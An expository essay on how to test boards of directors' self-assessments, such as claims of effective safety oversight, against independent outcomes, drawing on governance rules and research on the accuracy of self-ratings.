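# Checking Boards' Self-Assessments Against Independent Outcomes

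## What a board self-assessment claims, and what checking it means

A board of directors governs a company, hospital or charity and holds its managers to account. Many boards rate their own work, typically once a year. A *self-assessment* is a board's or committee's rating of how well it does its job, and directors usually give it through a questionnaire. The ratings matter outside the boardroom because organisations often publish them, or a statement based on them, as evidence of competent oversight.

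Suppose the nine directors of a company that runs chemical plants are asked to rate the statement "The board oversees safety effectively". Eight tick "strongly agree", one ticks "agree", and the company tells its shareholders that the board has reviewed its oversight of safety and found it effective. Whether a plant has had a fire doesn't settle whether the directors are right, since well-run plants have fires too and a plant that nobody supervises properly can go ten years without one. The directors' agreement doesn't settle it either, because all nine sat in the same meetings and heard the same reports. Checking the claim means examining evidence that the directors neither report nor control, and that ought to look different if they are wrong.

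### What boards do, and how they rate themselves

Directors do not run the plants, and most have other jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Should Board Directors Evaluate Themselves?* cites a survey that put a public company director's work at about 100 hours a year, plus another 200 for audit committee members. Boards delegate more detailed work to committees of a few directors each, commonly one for accounts and audit, one for executive pay and one for finding new directors. Some organisations add a safety committee, usually made up of directors, to oversee safety decisions.

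Boards oversee a company's work indirectly. Under the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rules for audit committees, the chief executive and senior managers assess and manage the company's risks, while the committee discusses the policies that govern how they do it. A safety committee is in much the same position. It learns about safety mostly from what managers tell it, so its members may rate themselves sincerely and still be wrong.

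Boards usually assess themselves with a questionnaire. The deputy chair, the senior independent director or the company secretary runs the exercise, according to *Measuring board effectiveness*, a guide by the recruitment and consulting firm Spencer Stuart. For *Self or other* (Booth and Nordberg, 2020), Booth observed evaluations at five companies and interviewed 17 directors who between them held 50 seats on the boards of listed companies. Each board used a form on its composition, its meetings, the information it received, its training, its dynamics and the leadership of its chair. Directors scored each topic from one (major improvement required) to three (no improvement necessary). Most answers were threes and nobody gave a one. The directors then discussed the results with only the company secretary in the room, and the record of these exercises contains no criticism of the board or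 its chair. Most requests for change concerned other people, such as managers who should send the board more information.

Some boards' self-assessments leave little or nothing to check later. An *MIT Sloan Management Review* article from the early years of the New York rule drew on a study of eight boards and sorted their methods by how structured the data collection was and how closely the board guarded the answers. At the loosest end, the chair announces that it is time for self-evaluation, says nobody will write anything down, and asks whether anyone wants to raise something, which leaves no rating at all. At the other end, an outside firm administers a well-known survey, keeps the answers confidential and destroys them on a schedule, perhaps 60 days after the project closes. The only record left may then be a general statement in the minutes.

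### Who requires it

*Evaluating boards* (Nordberg and Booth, 2019) traces board self-assessment to a 1950 *Harvard Business Review* article, which seems to have had little effect. The Toronto Stock Exchange asked listed companies for self-assessments in 1994, and the practice spread after the collapses of Enron, WorldCom and others in the early 2000s.

The main US rule requires the board of a company listed on the NYSE to evaluate itself at least once a year "to determine whether it and its committees are functioning effectively". Griffin and Hamilton quote this wording in *How Boards Can Self Evaluate* (2017) and add that the exchange gives no guidance on what the evaluation should cover. The 2026 text of the NYSE manual also requires the written charters of the audit, compensation and nominating committees to provide for an annual performance evaluation of each committee, and it makes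 the nominating committee responsible for overseeing the board's evaluation. Safety committees are not listed, so the rule covers them only through the general words "its committees". A company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes is exempt from having a nominating or compensation committee, and foreign companies may mostly follow the practice of their home country. Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, did not require committee evaluations when NACD's *Sample Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee Self-Evaluation* (2016) came out, though more and more of its companies were doing them anyway.

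British requirements are more extensive but less strict. The Financial Reporting Council's (FRC's) *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. Under its "comply or explain" approach, a listed company follows each provision or states in its annual report why it has not. Provision 21 calls for a formal and rigorous annual review of the board, its committees, the chair and the individual directors. It also says the chair should commission a regular review with an outside facilitator, at least every three years in the FTSE 350, the 350 largest listed companies. The three-year interval dates from 2010, but the wording about commissioning is newer. *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024), by the law firm White & Case, shows that the chair previously had only to "consider having" such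 a review and should now "commission" it. The FRC also renamed the exercise from "board evaluation" to "board performance review", according to its *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*.

Companies that follow the Code must describe how they conducted the review, how much contact the outside reviewer had with the directors, and "the outcomes and actions taken". Here "outcomes" means results of the review, such as a new induction programme, not whether anyone got hurt. The FRC monitors companies' statements by assessing the quality of reporting in a random sample of 100. A company could score well by describing a mistaken self-assessment clearly and completely. Neither the American nor the British rule requires anyone to compare a board's rating with what happened afterwards.

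### Structure, process and results

"Oversees safety effectively" can mean at least three things, and a director who ticks the box may mean one of them while someone living near the plant understands another.

In a self-assessment, a board may make claims about its structure, such as that it has a safety committee, that at least one member understands chemical plants, and that it meets often enough. Outsiders can check much of this from documents. Under the British Code, the annual report should give the number of board and committee meetings and each director's attendance, and NYSE companies must post the charters of their three required committees on their websites.

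A board's self-assessment may be a claim about process, meaning that the board questions managers, hears bad news in time and sometimes sends a proposal back. The evidence for such a claim is in minutes, board papers and the memories of people who were present, and outsiders seldom see any of it.

A self-assessment may instead make a claim about results, that fewer people are injured and less gas escapes than would under a worse board. This is the claim the neighbour cares about. It is also the hardest to establish, because the number of injuries also depends on the managers, the age of the equipment and luck, and the board's own effect may be small.

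In practice, evaluations tend to focus on the first two. Nordberg and Booth found that writing on the content of evaluations deals mainly with inputs such as directors' skills, structures such as committees, and activities such as agendas and attendance. Griffin and Hamilton likewise describe a tendency to concentrate on the board's constitution, its processes and its compliance with good practice. This focus is reasonable if the board limits its conclusions to those things. A board goes too far when it establishes that its committee exists and meets, and then reports that safety oversight works. It would need evidence to show whether committees that meet more, or question harder, preside over fewer injuries.

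Checking a board's self-assessment requires an *independent outcome*, a result that someone other than the board records and that the board cannot edit. A safety inspectorate's register of serious injuries would qualify, but the injury figures in the company's annual report would not, since managers compile them and the board approves the report. An *external review* is an assessment of a board by someone who does not sit on it, regardless of who pays for it. It may be more accurate than the directors' own view, but it is still an opinion about the board, and one can check it against outcomes in the same way.

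### Agreement among answers, and agreement with the world

People who defend a questionnaire often point to its reliability, usually meaning *internal consistency*, or how far the items agree with one another. The common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1 and rises with both the number of items and their average correlation. A long form can therefore have a high alpha even when its items correlate weakly. For example, a form with 20 items and an average correlation of only 0.3 has an alpha of about 0.9, which most researchers would call excellent.

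High internal consistency does not show that the answers are true. If directors on contented boards rate every item high and directors on quarrelsome boards rate every item low, the items will correlate strongly, but only because they all measure mood.

The neighbour needs the rating to have *criterion validity*, which is the degree to which a rating agrees with, or predicts, an independent measure of the thing rated. Nobody can compute this for the chemical company alone, because it requires comparing many boards. The method is to collect a self-rating and an outcome for each board, then check whether the boards that rated themselves higher also did better.

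The usual summary of the answer is the *correlation coefficient*, r. For each board, take the distance of its rating from the average rating and the distance of its outcome from the average outcome, each in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). Multiply the two, then average the products over all the boards:

r = average of (rating distance × outcome distance)

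If high ratings go with good outcomes and low ratings with bad ones, most of the products are positive, and so is r. It ranges from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling straight line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising one. An r of 0 means there is no straight-line relation. A count of injuries needs its sign reversed before r is calculated, so that higher means better.

The correlation r is easier to judge when converted into the chance that, of two boards drawn at random, the one with the higher self-rating also has the better outcome. If ratings and outcomes jointly follow a normal distribution, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. The last column of the table gives the chance for an easier case, in which one board's rating is one standard deviation above the average and the other's is one standard deviation below.

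| r | Correct guesses in 100, any two boards | Correct guesses in 100, ratings far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 67 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 86 |

If self-ratings correlate with outcomes at r = 0.1, they predict which of two boards did better barely more often than a coin flip would. At 0.3 they carry some information, which may be useful across a few hundred boards but is weak grounds for trusting any one board's rating. At 0.6 a large gap between two ratings deserves attention, although guessing that the higher-rated board did better is still wrong about one time in seven.

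The way r is calculated limits what it can show in two ways. If every board added a full point to its score, r would not change, so a high correlation is possible even when all boards overrate themselves, and it cannot establish whether "effective" is true in any absolute sense. The calculation also requires scores that vary between boards. On forms like the ones Booth and Nordberg saw, where most answers were the top score, boards' ratings may differ too little to rank them.

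### Two uses of the same form

Boards do self-assessments for two purposes, and criterion validity is decisive for only one of them.

One purpose of a self-assessment is to start a discussion among the directors. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a large American corporation whose chief executive brought his senior managers to board meetings so that directors could question them. The self-evaluation revealed that directors were holding back criticism because they did not want to embarrass him in front of his subordinates, so the company cut the number of managers in the room. The exercise helped by giving people an occasion to speak, which did not require an accurate score. There is some wider evidence that evaluations have consequences of this kind. In a survey of 29 company secretaries at large British companies, cited by Booth and Nordberg, evaluations contributed to a director's resignation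 in nearly a third of cases. Wrong ratings do some damage, since a board that gives itself full marks for safety will probably discuss something else, but the discussion can still be worth having.

The second purpose is to assure outsiders, such as shareholders, regulators, insurers or local residents, so the rating has to indicate how well the board actually performs. If boards that call themselves effective do no better than other boards, the statement in the annual report is worthless as assurance, however honestly the directors filled in the form. Carillion, a British outsourcing company, said in its last annual report that a specialist firm had evaluated its board and found it "highly effective". The company collapsed within months. One case cannot establish how often such verdicts are wrong, but it shows what a shareholder can lose by relying on one.

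The two purposes also conflict. A director who expects outsiders to read the answers, or a court to order their release, has good reason to soften them. American directors cannot count on secrecy, because Delaware courts have declined to treat a board's critical self-analysis as privileged, according to *MIT Sloan Management Review*. In a 2014 survey by the accountancy firm PwC, which Booth and Nordberg also cite, 91 per cent of directors thought their self-evaluation at least somewhat effective, and 70 per cent had trouble being frank. Those figures are much easier to reconcile if "effective" meant useful to the board than if it meant accurate. Spencer Stuart, which has an interest in the point because it sells outside-led reviews, says that "those who mark their own homework are likely to award high grades." Nordberg and Booth doubt that any single formula can serve both board development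 and accountability to outsiders.

Testing the assurance takes four steps, and their order matters. The evaluator first chooses the ratings and determines whether the claim is about structure, process or results. The evaluator then chooses outcomes that should differ if the claim is false, before seeing how they turned out, because with enough outcomes to pick from, almost any board can look good or bad. The third step is to compare the ratings with the outcomes across as many boards as the records allow. The last is to interpret the comparison, which includes asking what besides the board's quality could have produced the same number.

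## How accurately people and groups rate themselves

Researchers have compared self-ratings with measured performance in thousands of studies of students, employees, athletes and doctors, but in far fewer studies of boards. The general findings are still a sensible starting point, because directors are also rating their own work.

### Individuals against an outside measure

In 1982 Mabe and West pooled 55 studies in which people rated an ability that researchers also measured. The average correlation between self-rating and measured ability was 0.29, but correlations varied so much across comparisons (a standard deviation of 0.25) that values near zero and around 0.5 were both fairly common. Zell and Krizan report these figures in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014). They also averaged 22 meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of many studies into one estimate.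 Their average, which included Mabe and West's result, was also 0.29. At that correlation, if two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher self-rating performs better about 59 times in 100.

The 22 estimates ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's manner whether they are lying, to 0.63 for language skills. Zell and Krizan think feedback explains much of the difference. A language learner who uses the wrong word soon finds out, but someone who suspects a lie rarely learns whether they were right.

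Measurement error is part of the reason the correlation is low, because an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. In ten meta-analyses that reported both corrected and uncorrected correlations, correcting for this error raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35. The overall estimate is also approximate, because some samples appear in more than one meta-analysis and Zell and Krizan weighted the meta-analyses equally regardless of size.

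Employees' self-ratings are usually compared with their supervisors' ratings. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, found an average correlation of 0.22 between the two across 115 samples with 37,752 people, or 0.34 after correction. Employees also rated themselves higher than their supervisors did, by an average of 0.32 of a standard deviation in Western samples. If supervisors' ratings follow a normal distribution, the average self-rating would be higher than roughly 63 per cent of them. A supervisor's rating is also an opinion, so some of the disagreement may be due to the supervisor's error.

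Doctors resemble directors more than students do, because they are trained professionals whom the public expects to know their own limits. In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) looked for studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an exam, an audit of patient charts or an observed encounter with an actor playing a patient. They found 17 studies containing 20 comparisons. Seven showed a positive association, and the other 13 showed little, no or an inverse relationship.

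In one study, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence at injecting a knee joint and then injected a simulated knee. The more confident ones tended to do worse (r = −0.25). In another study, 17 British GPs with extra training in children's palliative care listed what they still needed to learn. They also kept diaries, which researchers used to draw up a separate list of needs. The GPs named medical topics but missed eight of the eleven most highly rated needs. Those eight concerned ethics, coping, communication and teamwork.

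This evidence is rough. One study had only 12 participants, only one study mentioned hiding the self-ratings from the outside assessor, and the measures varied too much for Davis and colleagues to pool the results. But the poor results did not depend on specialty or level of training, so there is little reason to think that senior people rate themselves more accurately.

### Scores that are too high, and scores in the wrong order

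Self-ratings can be too high or too low on average (*level bias*), or they can rank boards in the wrong order (*ranking error*). Suppose five boards each score themselves out of ten, and someone knows their true quality on the same scale.

| Board | True score | Self-rating if every board adds two | Self-rating if A and E swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 |
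| D | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Average error | | +2 | 0 |
| Correlation with true score | | 1 | −0.6 |

If all five boards overrate themselves by two points, a reader can still tell which is best. But if A and E swap ratings, the average is exactly right even though the worst board looks like the best.

Level bias is fairly easy to correct. If an assessor scores a sample of the boards on the same scale and finds that self-ratings run two points high, the assessor can subtract two points from all the other boards' ratings. Subtraction doesn't correct ranking error, because nobody can tell from the self-ratings alone which boards are in the wrong order. Correcting the order requires new information about each board, from better questions, other raters or outcomes.

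On a short scale, level bias can cause ranking errors. If the form above stopped at seven, adding two points would give C, D and E the same top score, and no later correction could separate them. This could easily happen on the three-point forms that Booth and Nordberg saw, which had rows of threes.

Most research on self-rating measures only whether people's ratings rank them in the right order. In *Beyond the Correlation Coefficient in Studies of Self-Assessment Accuracy*, a reply to Zell and Krizan, Dunning and Helzer (2014) urged researchers to also measure bias, meaning whether the ratings are too high or too low, because there are indirect hints that the two have different psychological causes. The evidence on bias mostly suggests that people rate themselves too high. Several studies have found that the average person claims to be above average, according to *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware*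 (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008).

To measure level bias, a researcher needs the rating and the result on the same scale. Davis and colleagues criticised two studies for comparing doctors' confidence ratings with their marks in a practical exam without justifying the comparison. Boards' self-assessments have the same problem. "Strongly agree" does not correspond to any particular number of injuries, so a researcher can test whether boards that agree more strongly have fewer injuries, but cannot say how many points too high they scored themselves.

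### The Kruger–Dunning dispute

If weak boards were also the worst judges of themselves, self-assessment would fail for the boards that shareholders most need to identify. The best-known evidence for such a pattern among individuals comes from a 1999 paper by the psychologists Kruger and Dunning, who tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate how they ranked against others. Students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12 per cent of people on average, but thought they had done better than about 62 per cent. The best students underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people have trouble recognising their own mistakes, since someone who can't write a grammatical sentence will also struggle to notice an ungrammatical one.

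Critics reply that *regression to the mean* would produce much of this pattern by itself. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. Suppose self-rating and performance correlate at 0.29 and jointly follow a normal distribution, everyone is equally good at judging themselves, and there is no general optimism. People in the bottom quarter of performance will then place themselves at about the 40th percentile on average, and people in the top quarter at about the 60th. If everyone also adds 20 points out of optimism, the bottom quarter will claim the 60th percentile and the top quarter the 80th, when their true averages are about the 12th and 88th. The least able will seem to overrate themselves greatly and the most able to underrate themselves slightly, even though ability has no effect on insight in this example.

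Some of this regression comes from luck, since a few people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day. Researchers can remove that part by sorting people on one test and measuring them on a second. They can also look for patterns that regression alone would not produce. If weak performers have less insight, their self-ratings should scatter more widely than other people's, or the line relating self-rating to performance should bend at the low end.

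The evidence supports a milder claim than the popular one, that people tend to overrate themselves and that their ratings are a poor guide to who is better. Studies that ask people about each answer separately also give some support to the double burden, since weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Davis and colleagues describe family-medicine residents who scored in the lowest quarter on an exam and predicted their own marks poorly, but that comparison is open to the regression objection. Someone evaluating a bad board should therefore expect its self-rating to be too high, but needn't assume that bad boards are worse than other boards at judging themselves.

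### Groups that know how they did

Combining nine directors' opinions might seem to cure individual error. It cures only the errors that the directors don't share. If each director's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two directors correlate at c, then the error in the average of n ratings has standard deviation

s × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

Averaging the ratings of nine directors cuts the typical error by two thirds if their errors are independent (c = 0). If c is 0.5, which is plausible for people who sit in the same meetings and read the same papers, averaging cuts the error by only a quarter, and adding a hundred more directors would barely help.

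All the directors know how things turned out. Researchers who study organisations often ask members to describe their group, then correlate the descriptions with performance. They have found, for example, that high-performing groups describe themselves as more cohesive. The psychologist Barry Staw offered another interpretation of such results in a working paper, *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (1974). Members may infer from the performance what their group must have been like.

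In an experiment published in 1975, Staw had groups of students work on a finance puzzle for 30 minutes, then gave each group a fictitious report of how well it had done. The students then described themselves, their colleagues and their group. McElroy (1979) recounts in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research* that students told they had done well described all three significantly more favourably, although their groups had not performed significantly better. Because Staw assigned the reports at random, better teamwork is not a plausible explanation for this difference.

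The effect might be weaker among people who know each other well, since people who have spent only half an hour together have little else to judge by. McElroy, Chacko and Downey (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, repeated the experiment with new groups and with groups of students who had worked together for 12 weeks. The new groups reproduced Staw's result almost exactly, and shared history reduced the effect in the established groups less than the researchers had expected. McElroy reports that history affected how motivated the students said they were but did not change how the feedback affected their descriptions of their group.

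Spending twelve weeks in a student group is still very different from spending years on a board. McElroy also pointed out that Staw had measured some characteristics with a single question, but a board form with only one question on safety has the same weakness.

The *halo effect* is the tendency to rate a process as good because its results are known to be good. For example, directors of a chemical company may rate their safety oversight highly because the company has gone ten years without a fire. Across many companies, such ratings would correlate with accident records through reverse causation, but they would add no information to those records. If directors rate their oversight before the results come in, those results cannot have influenced the rating, although earlier ones may have.

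People who know an organisation's results can also misjudge how it works. The economists Bloom, Van Reenen and colleagues have surveyed management practices in thousands of firms. Their interviewers ask managers open questions, such as how they set targets and track performance, and score the answers against a fixed grid without telling the managers. At the end, they ask the managers how well the firm is managed overall. Most managers rated their firm above average, and their ratings were almost unrelated to the interview-based scores.

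The managers' ratings are a closer parallel to a board's self-assessment than a student's rating of his grammar is, because the managers were judging an organisation they helped to run. The interview scores are also judgements, but firms with higher interview scores tend to be more productive, which is some reason to prefer those scores to the managers' own ratings.

### Why directors are especially exposed

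None of these studies tested directors, but directors' work has most of the features that go with poor self-insight. Directors get little feedback. A surgeon often learns within days whether an operation went wrong, while a safety committee that accepts a weak maintenance plan may not see a fire for years, and even then may not know whether a better plan would have prevented it. Some of the feedback directors get is also likely to be flattering. Zell and Krizan note that people tend to take praise as a sign of their ability even when the person giving it wants to win favour, and executives have an obvious reason to compliment the board that sets their pay.

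"Effective oversight" is also vague, so directors can define it by whatever they do well, much as people judge how athletic they are by the sports they are best at. A board that reads its papers closely may think effective oversight means close reading.

Directors rely on managers for safety information, so if the board papers leave out a near miss, all nine directors will overestimate safety, and averaging their answers won't reveal the error. Surveys of hospital board chairs have also found overestimates of this kind.

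Directors also have reputational and legal reasons to soften their written self-assessments, even when they judge themselves accurately in private. Most people in the general research had much less to lose, so a correlation of 0.29 may well be too high an estimate for ratings that boards publish.

### When self-ratings are more accurate

Zell and Krizan also compared correlations under different conditions, using the meta-analyses that reported them.

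| Condition compared | First | Second | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question / general question | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7 |
| Objective measure / someone's judgement | 0.30 | 0.22 | 4 for each |
| Familiar task / unfamiliar task | 0.32 | 0.26 | 2 |
| Simple task / highly complex task | 0.32 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Rating after the task / before it | 0.29 | 0.27 | 4 |

They did not test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce, and some rest on only two meta-analyses. Asking specific questions is the condition with the broadest support and the easiest for a board to adopt. Krizan's explanation, in an Iowa State University article (2014), is that precise criteria leave people less freedom to interpret the ability in their own way. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier review in which health professionals' general ratings of their performance over a long period were even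 less accurate than their ratings of factual knowledge. Annual board questionnaires usually ask for this kind of general rating.

One small study points the other way. After 12 residents assessed a patient for dementia, they and the faculty observing them agreed on six of seven general ratings but on none of 17 specific behaviours, according to Davis and colleagues. Perhaps both groups shared an overall impression but didn't remember the details well. The study is too small to outweigh the larger body of evidence, but it suggests that specific questions work best when people have a record to consult.

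People seem to rate themselves more accurately when they have stated criteria and practice. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* combined 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found an average correlation of 0.466. The correlation varied with training and with the presence and form of rating criteria. Even at the average, someone using self-ratings to pick the better of two people would be right only about 65 times in 100. Training can also improve how well self-ratings rank people without correcting ratings that are too high or too low overall. In the knee-injection study, a course brought confidence and skill somewhat closer together, but the participants remained overconfident.

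Practice may improve the accuracy of self-ratings only up to a point. In *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010) pooled studies from education and workplace training and found that people's ratings of what they knew correlated most strongly with their motivation and satisfaction. The ratings correlated only moderately with what people had learned, even when learners practised rating themselves and received feedback. A director's rating of the board may similarly reflect how much he enjoys serving on it.

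Another suggestion, which *Self-evaluations in adult education and training* attributes to Mabe and West, is to write instructions that make people compare themselves with others instead of relying on a vague notion such as "above average". Directors who sit on several boards could say from experience whether this safety committee hears about problems sooner or later than the other one they serve on. But Zell and Krizan found mixed evidence on comparative questions, partly because people often ignore the comparison when they answer.

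People also seem to claim less when a later test could prove them wrong. Forsyth and Schlenker (1977), in *Attributing the causes of group performance*, cite earlier research in which people who expected to do similar tasks again gave themselves less credit for what they had just done. A board could try telling directors, before they fill in the self-assessment, that someone will compare their answers with the minutes and the safety inspectorate's records. Fear of liability might still lead directors to claim more.

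A form that followed this advice would replace the statement "The board oversees safety effectively" with the question "How many times in the past year did the committee send a safety proposal back to managers?" Directors could look up the answer and an outsider with access to the minutes could check it, though it would still describe process rather than results.

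## Choosing the ratings and the outcomes to compare

The best-known published questionnaires ask directors how far they agree with general statements about their board. Like these, most board forms don't ask for facts that an outsider could count. Researchers have "validated" several of the published questionnaires, but they have used the word for quite different tests, some of which involved no outcome.

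### Three published questionnaires

The Board Self-Assessment Questionnaire (BSAQ) came out of American research on what makes non-profit boards effective. Directors rate 65 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements cover six dimensions: whether the board understands the organisation's culture and values (12 items), keeps its members informed (12), works well as a group (11), thinks through complex problems (10), maintains good relations with stakeholders (8) and helps set long-term direction (12). *The Nonprofit Board as a Team* (Nicholson, Newton and McGregor-Lowndes, 2012) lists earlier versions with 69, 73 and 37 items, so anyone comparing BSAQ scores from two studies should check that the directors answered the same version.

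Holland (1991), in *Self-assessment by nonprofit boards*, an early article on the BSAQ, asked whether nonprofit boards can evaluate themselves accurately. Jackson and Holland (1998), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Nonprofit Boards*, then compared the scores of 623 board members at 34 organisations with financial indicators, among other checks. For English hospitals, "validated" had a narrower meaning. *Do Hospital Boards matter for better, safer, patient care?* used *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying scores that could account for the correlations among many answers. The answers of 334 board members fitted the six dimensions, with one main factor in each. Like internal consistency, a good fit doesn't show that the answers are true. The study compared the scores with other records in a separate step afterwards.

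*The Governance Self-Assessment Checklist* (Gill, Flynn and Reissing, 2005) introduces a longer form for non-profit and public bodies in Canada. Directors score 144 positive statements from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), in twelve subscales that include board culture, financial stewardship and risk management. Gill and colleagues checked the form's internal consistency and compared boards' scores with outsiders' ratings of 27 organisations. This comparison comes closer to testing criterion validity, but the outsiders were also giving opinions, and they rated the organisation rather than its board.

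The two sets of ratings also overlapped. The checklist's 15-item short form includes a statement that the organisation is financially sound, and the outsiders rated how well it acquired adequate financial resources. The ratings would therefore probably correlate even if the directors could not judge how good their own oversight was. An evaluator should remove items that describe the organisation's results before testing whether a rating predicts those results.

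Asahak, Albrecht and colleagues (2018), in *Boards of Directors*, started with 120 statements that 1,546 Australian directors had rated on a seven-point scale. A consulting firm had collected the ratings over nine years, for its clients' board evaluations and partly for its own marketing. The researchers looked for groups of related statements in about half of the answers and checked the grouping on the rest, which left 38 statements in eleven dimensions. The questionnaire was "validated" in the sense that the grouping held up. The data included no outcomes, and the researchers wrote that external validity "could not be assessed".

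None of the three forms has a dimension specifically for safety. All twelve subscales of the Canadian checklist loaded on a single component, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variation among them, so a board's score for risk management may mostly reflect its general opinion of itself. Nicholson and colleagues make this criticism of both the checklist and the BSAQ. The eleven Australian dimensions are more distinct, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.64, so they are the better starting point for testing a claim about risk.

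### Whose answers to use

Asking only the chair takes just one form per board, but the chair is then rating meetings that he or she runs. Asking all the directors is better if most of them reply. Gill and colleagues required answers from at least three quarters of each board. The English hospital researchers accepted any board with at least one reply and received an average of 3.6 per hospital organisation, although most boards had ten to fifteen members. About half the respondents were executives, who sit on English hospital boards alongside outside directors. An evaluator who wants to know how well the outside directors oversee the executives should keep the two groups' scores separate.

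How people rate a board depends heavily on how close they are to it. For *Board effectiveness* (2026), the accountancy firm PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, asked senior executives at public companies to rate their board's overall effectiveness.

| Executive's contact with the board | Rated the board excellent or good |
|---|---|
| Sits on it | 95% |
| Attends every meeting | 71% |
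| Attends most meetings | 45% |
| Attends some meetings | 26% |
| Deals mainly with its committees | 21% |
| Rarely deals with it | 17% |

The groups at the two ends are small. In *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness* (Morrison, 2026), 11 per cent of the 524 executives (about 58 people) sat on the board and 6 per cent (about 31) rarely dealt with it. They also worked at different companies, so they were not rating the same boards, and the board members here are executives, not outside directors. PwC suggests that greater exposure may give people a more nuanced view of the board. Members may equally be flattering themselves, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations. PwC also has an interest in the subject, since it recommends that boards hire an independent facilitator and directs readers to its own guidance on board assessments.

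Executives also differ among themselves. MacLellan (2023), in *CEOs and CFOs disagree on how effective their boards are*, reports that in an earlier edition of the survey chief executives were much more positive than finance chiefs, heads of human resources and other senior managers. Executives do not always give lower scores than directors. In the Canadian study, boards and their executive directors (the organisations' chief executives) gave average scores that did not differ significantly on any of the twelve subscales. However, they still disagreed about which boards were better. On three subscales, including risk management, the correlation between a board's score and its executive director's score was not distinguishable from zero.

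Executives are worth asking because they know what the board has not heard. Nearly a third of executives in the PwC survey thought management could be more open about key risks or internal challenges. Most staff never see the board at work, so they would be guessing if asked to rate it. But they can say whether it is safe to report a problem and whether anyone acts on the report, so their answers are more useful as an outcome than as another rating of the board.

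### Combining the answers

Researchers usually average the directors' answers, but an average can hide the answer that matters most. On a four-point scale, a board of nine averages 3.78 whether eight directors "strongly agree" and one "disagrees", or seven "strongly agree" and two "agree". The director who disagrees may be the only one who visits the plants. Alongside the average, researchers can easily record the lowest answer and the number of directors who disagreed.

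An average of a few answers also separates boards poorly. Let ρ be the share of the variation in single directors' answers that comes from differences between boards, with the rest coming from differences between directors on the same board. The reliability of an average of k answers is then

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, averaging nine answers gives a reliability of 0.69, and averaging 3.6 gives 0.47. In the second case, more than half of the variation in the boards' scores depends on which directors happened to reply.

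Nearly unanimous agreement is a bigger problem, and a longer scale does not necessarily solve it. The Australian directors used a seven-point scale, and their average for the chair's leadership was still about 6. Their average was only about 4, with a wider spread, for the board self-assessment items, which asked whether the board comprehensively assesses its chair, its committee chairs and each director. Perhaps directors find it harder to agree out of goodwill that something happened than that something is good.

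An evaluator should therefore check the spread of the ratings before looking at any outcomes. If almost every board has the same score, the evaluator should report that and stop, because shareholders can't use the ratings to tell boards apart either. If some items vary, the evaluator can base the score on those. Clearer labels on future forms may help spread the ratings. In the Canadian study, for example, the outsiders used a five-point scale whose top score meant a level that only a handful of exceptional organisations reach.

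### Turning a vague item into a testable one

One of the Australian items reads "Our Board receives appropriate information on how our organization's risks are managed". A director can sincerely agree with this whatever happens, because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. A safety committee at the chemical company could use this item instead:

"We are told of any serious incident within 48 hours."

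The new item still needs definitions. "Serious" could mean any injury or gas release that the law requires the company to report to the safety inspectorate. "We" could mean every member of the committee. The 48 hours should start when the incident happens, not when head office hears of it, and "told" should mean a dated message, not a remark at the next meeting. The evaluator can then look for a message to the committee about each serious incident in the inspectorate's register. If the register lists eight for the year and five messages arrived in time, the correct answer was "five out of eight".

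Starting from the register matters because directors cannot count incidents they never heard about. A committee whose managers don't tell it about incidents will probably answer "always", and the comparison will show the error. The committee's answer and the register are also on the same scale, so the evaluator can measure level bias as well as ranking error. For example, a committee that claimed eight out of eight when the register showed five overrated itself by three incidents.

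Making an item testable narrows its claim. A committee can hear about every incident within two days and do nothing about any of them, and managers who know they are being timed may send prompt messages with little in them. The form therefore needs a few testable items, including some on what the committee did next. For example, one item on the Canadian checklist is whether directors are confident that the board would manage any crisis it could reasonably anticipate. A testable version would be whether the board rehearsed a crisis in the past year and completed the resulting actions by their due dates.

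### Fixing the ratings first

Besides the halo effect on directors' ratings, the comparison may be biased by an evaluator who knows the results and, without meaning to deceive, chooses the subscale that fits them best. The BSAQ gives seven scores, one for each of its six dimensions and a total, and the English hospital researchers had 13 measures of safety and quality, which makes 91 possible pairings. Even if the ratings contained no information, four or five pairings would still be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance.

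To prevent this, the evaluator should write down which boards and respondents count, which items make up the score, how to combine the answers, what to do about missing ones, and which outcomes to use over which period. Someone outside the organisation should hold a dated copy. The outcome period should begin after the last director has answered. In the English study, the researchers compared boards' scores with the 2012 staff survey, but some board members filled in the form between February and April 2013, after staff had answered that survey. Those members may have seen the survey results first, which strict timing would have ruled out.

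Directors will remember earlier years, so the evaluator should also collect outcomes from before the rating and check whether the rating adds any information beyond the organisation's past record.

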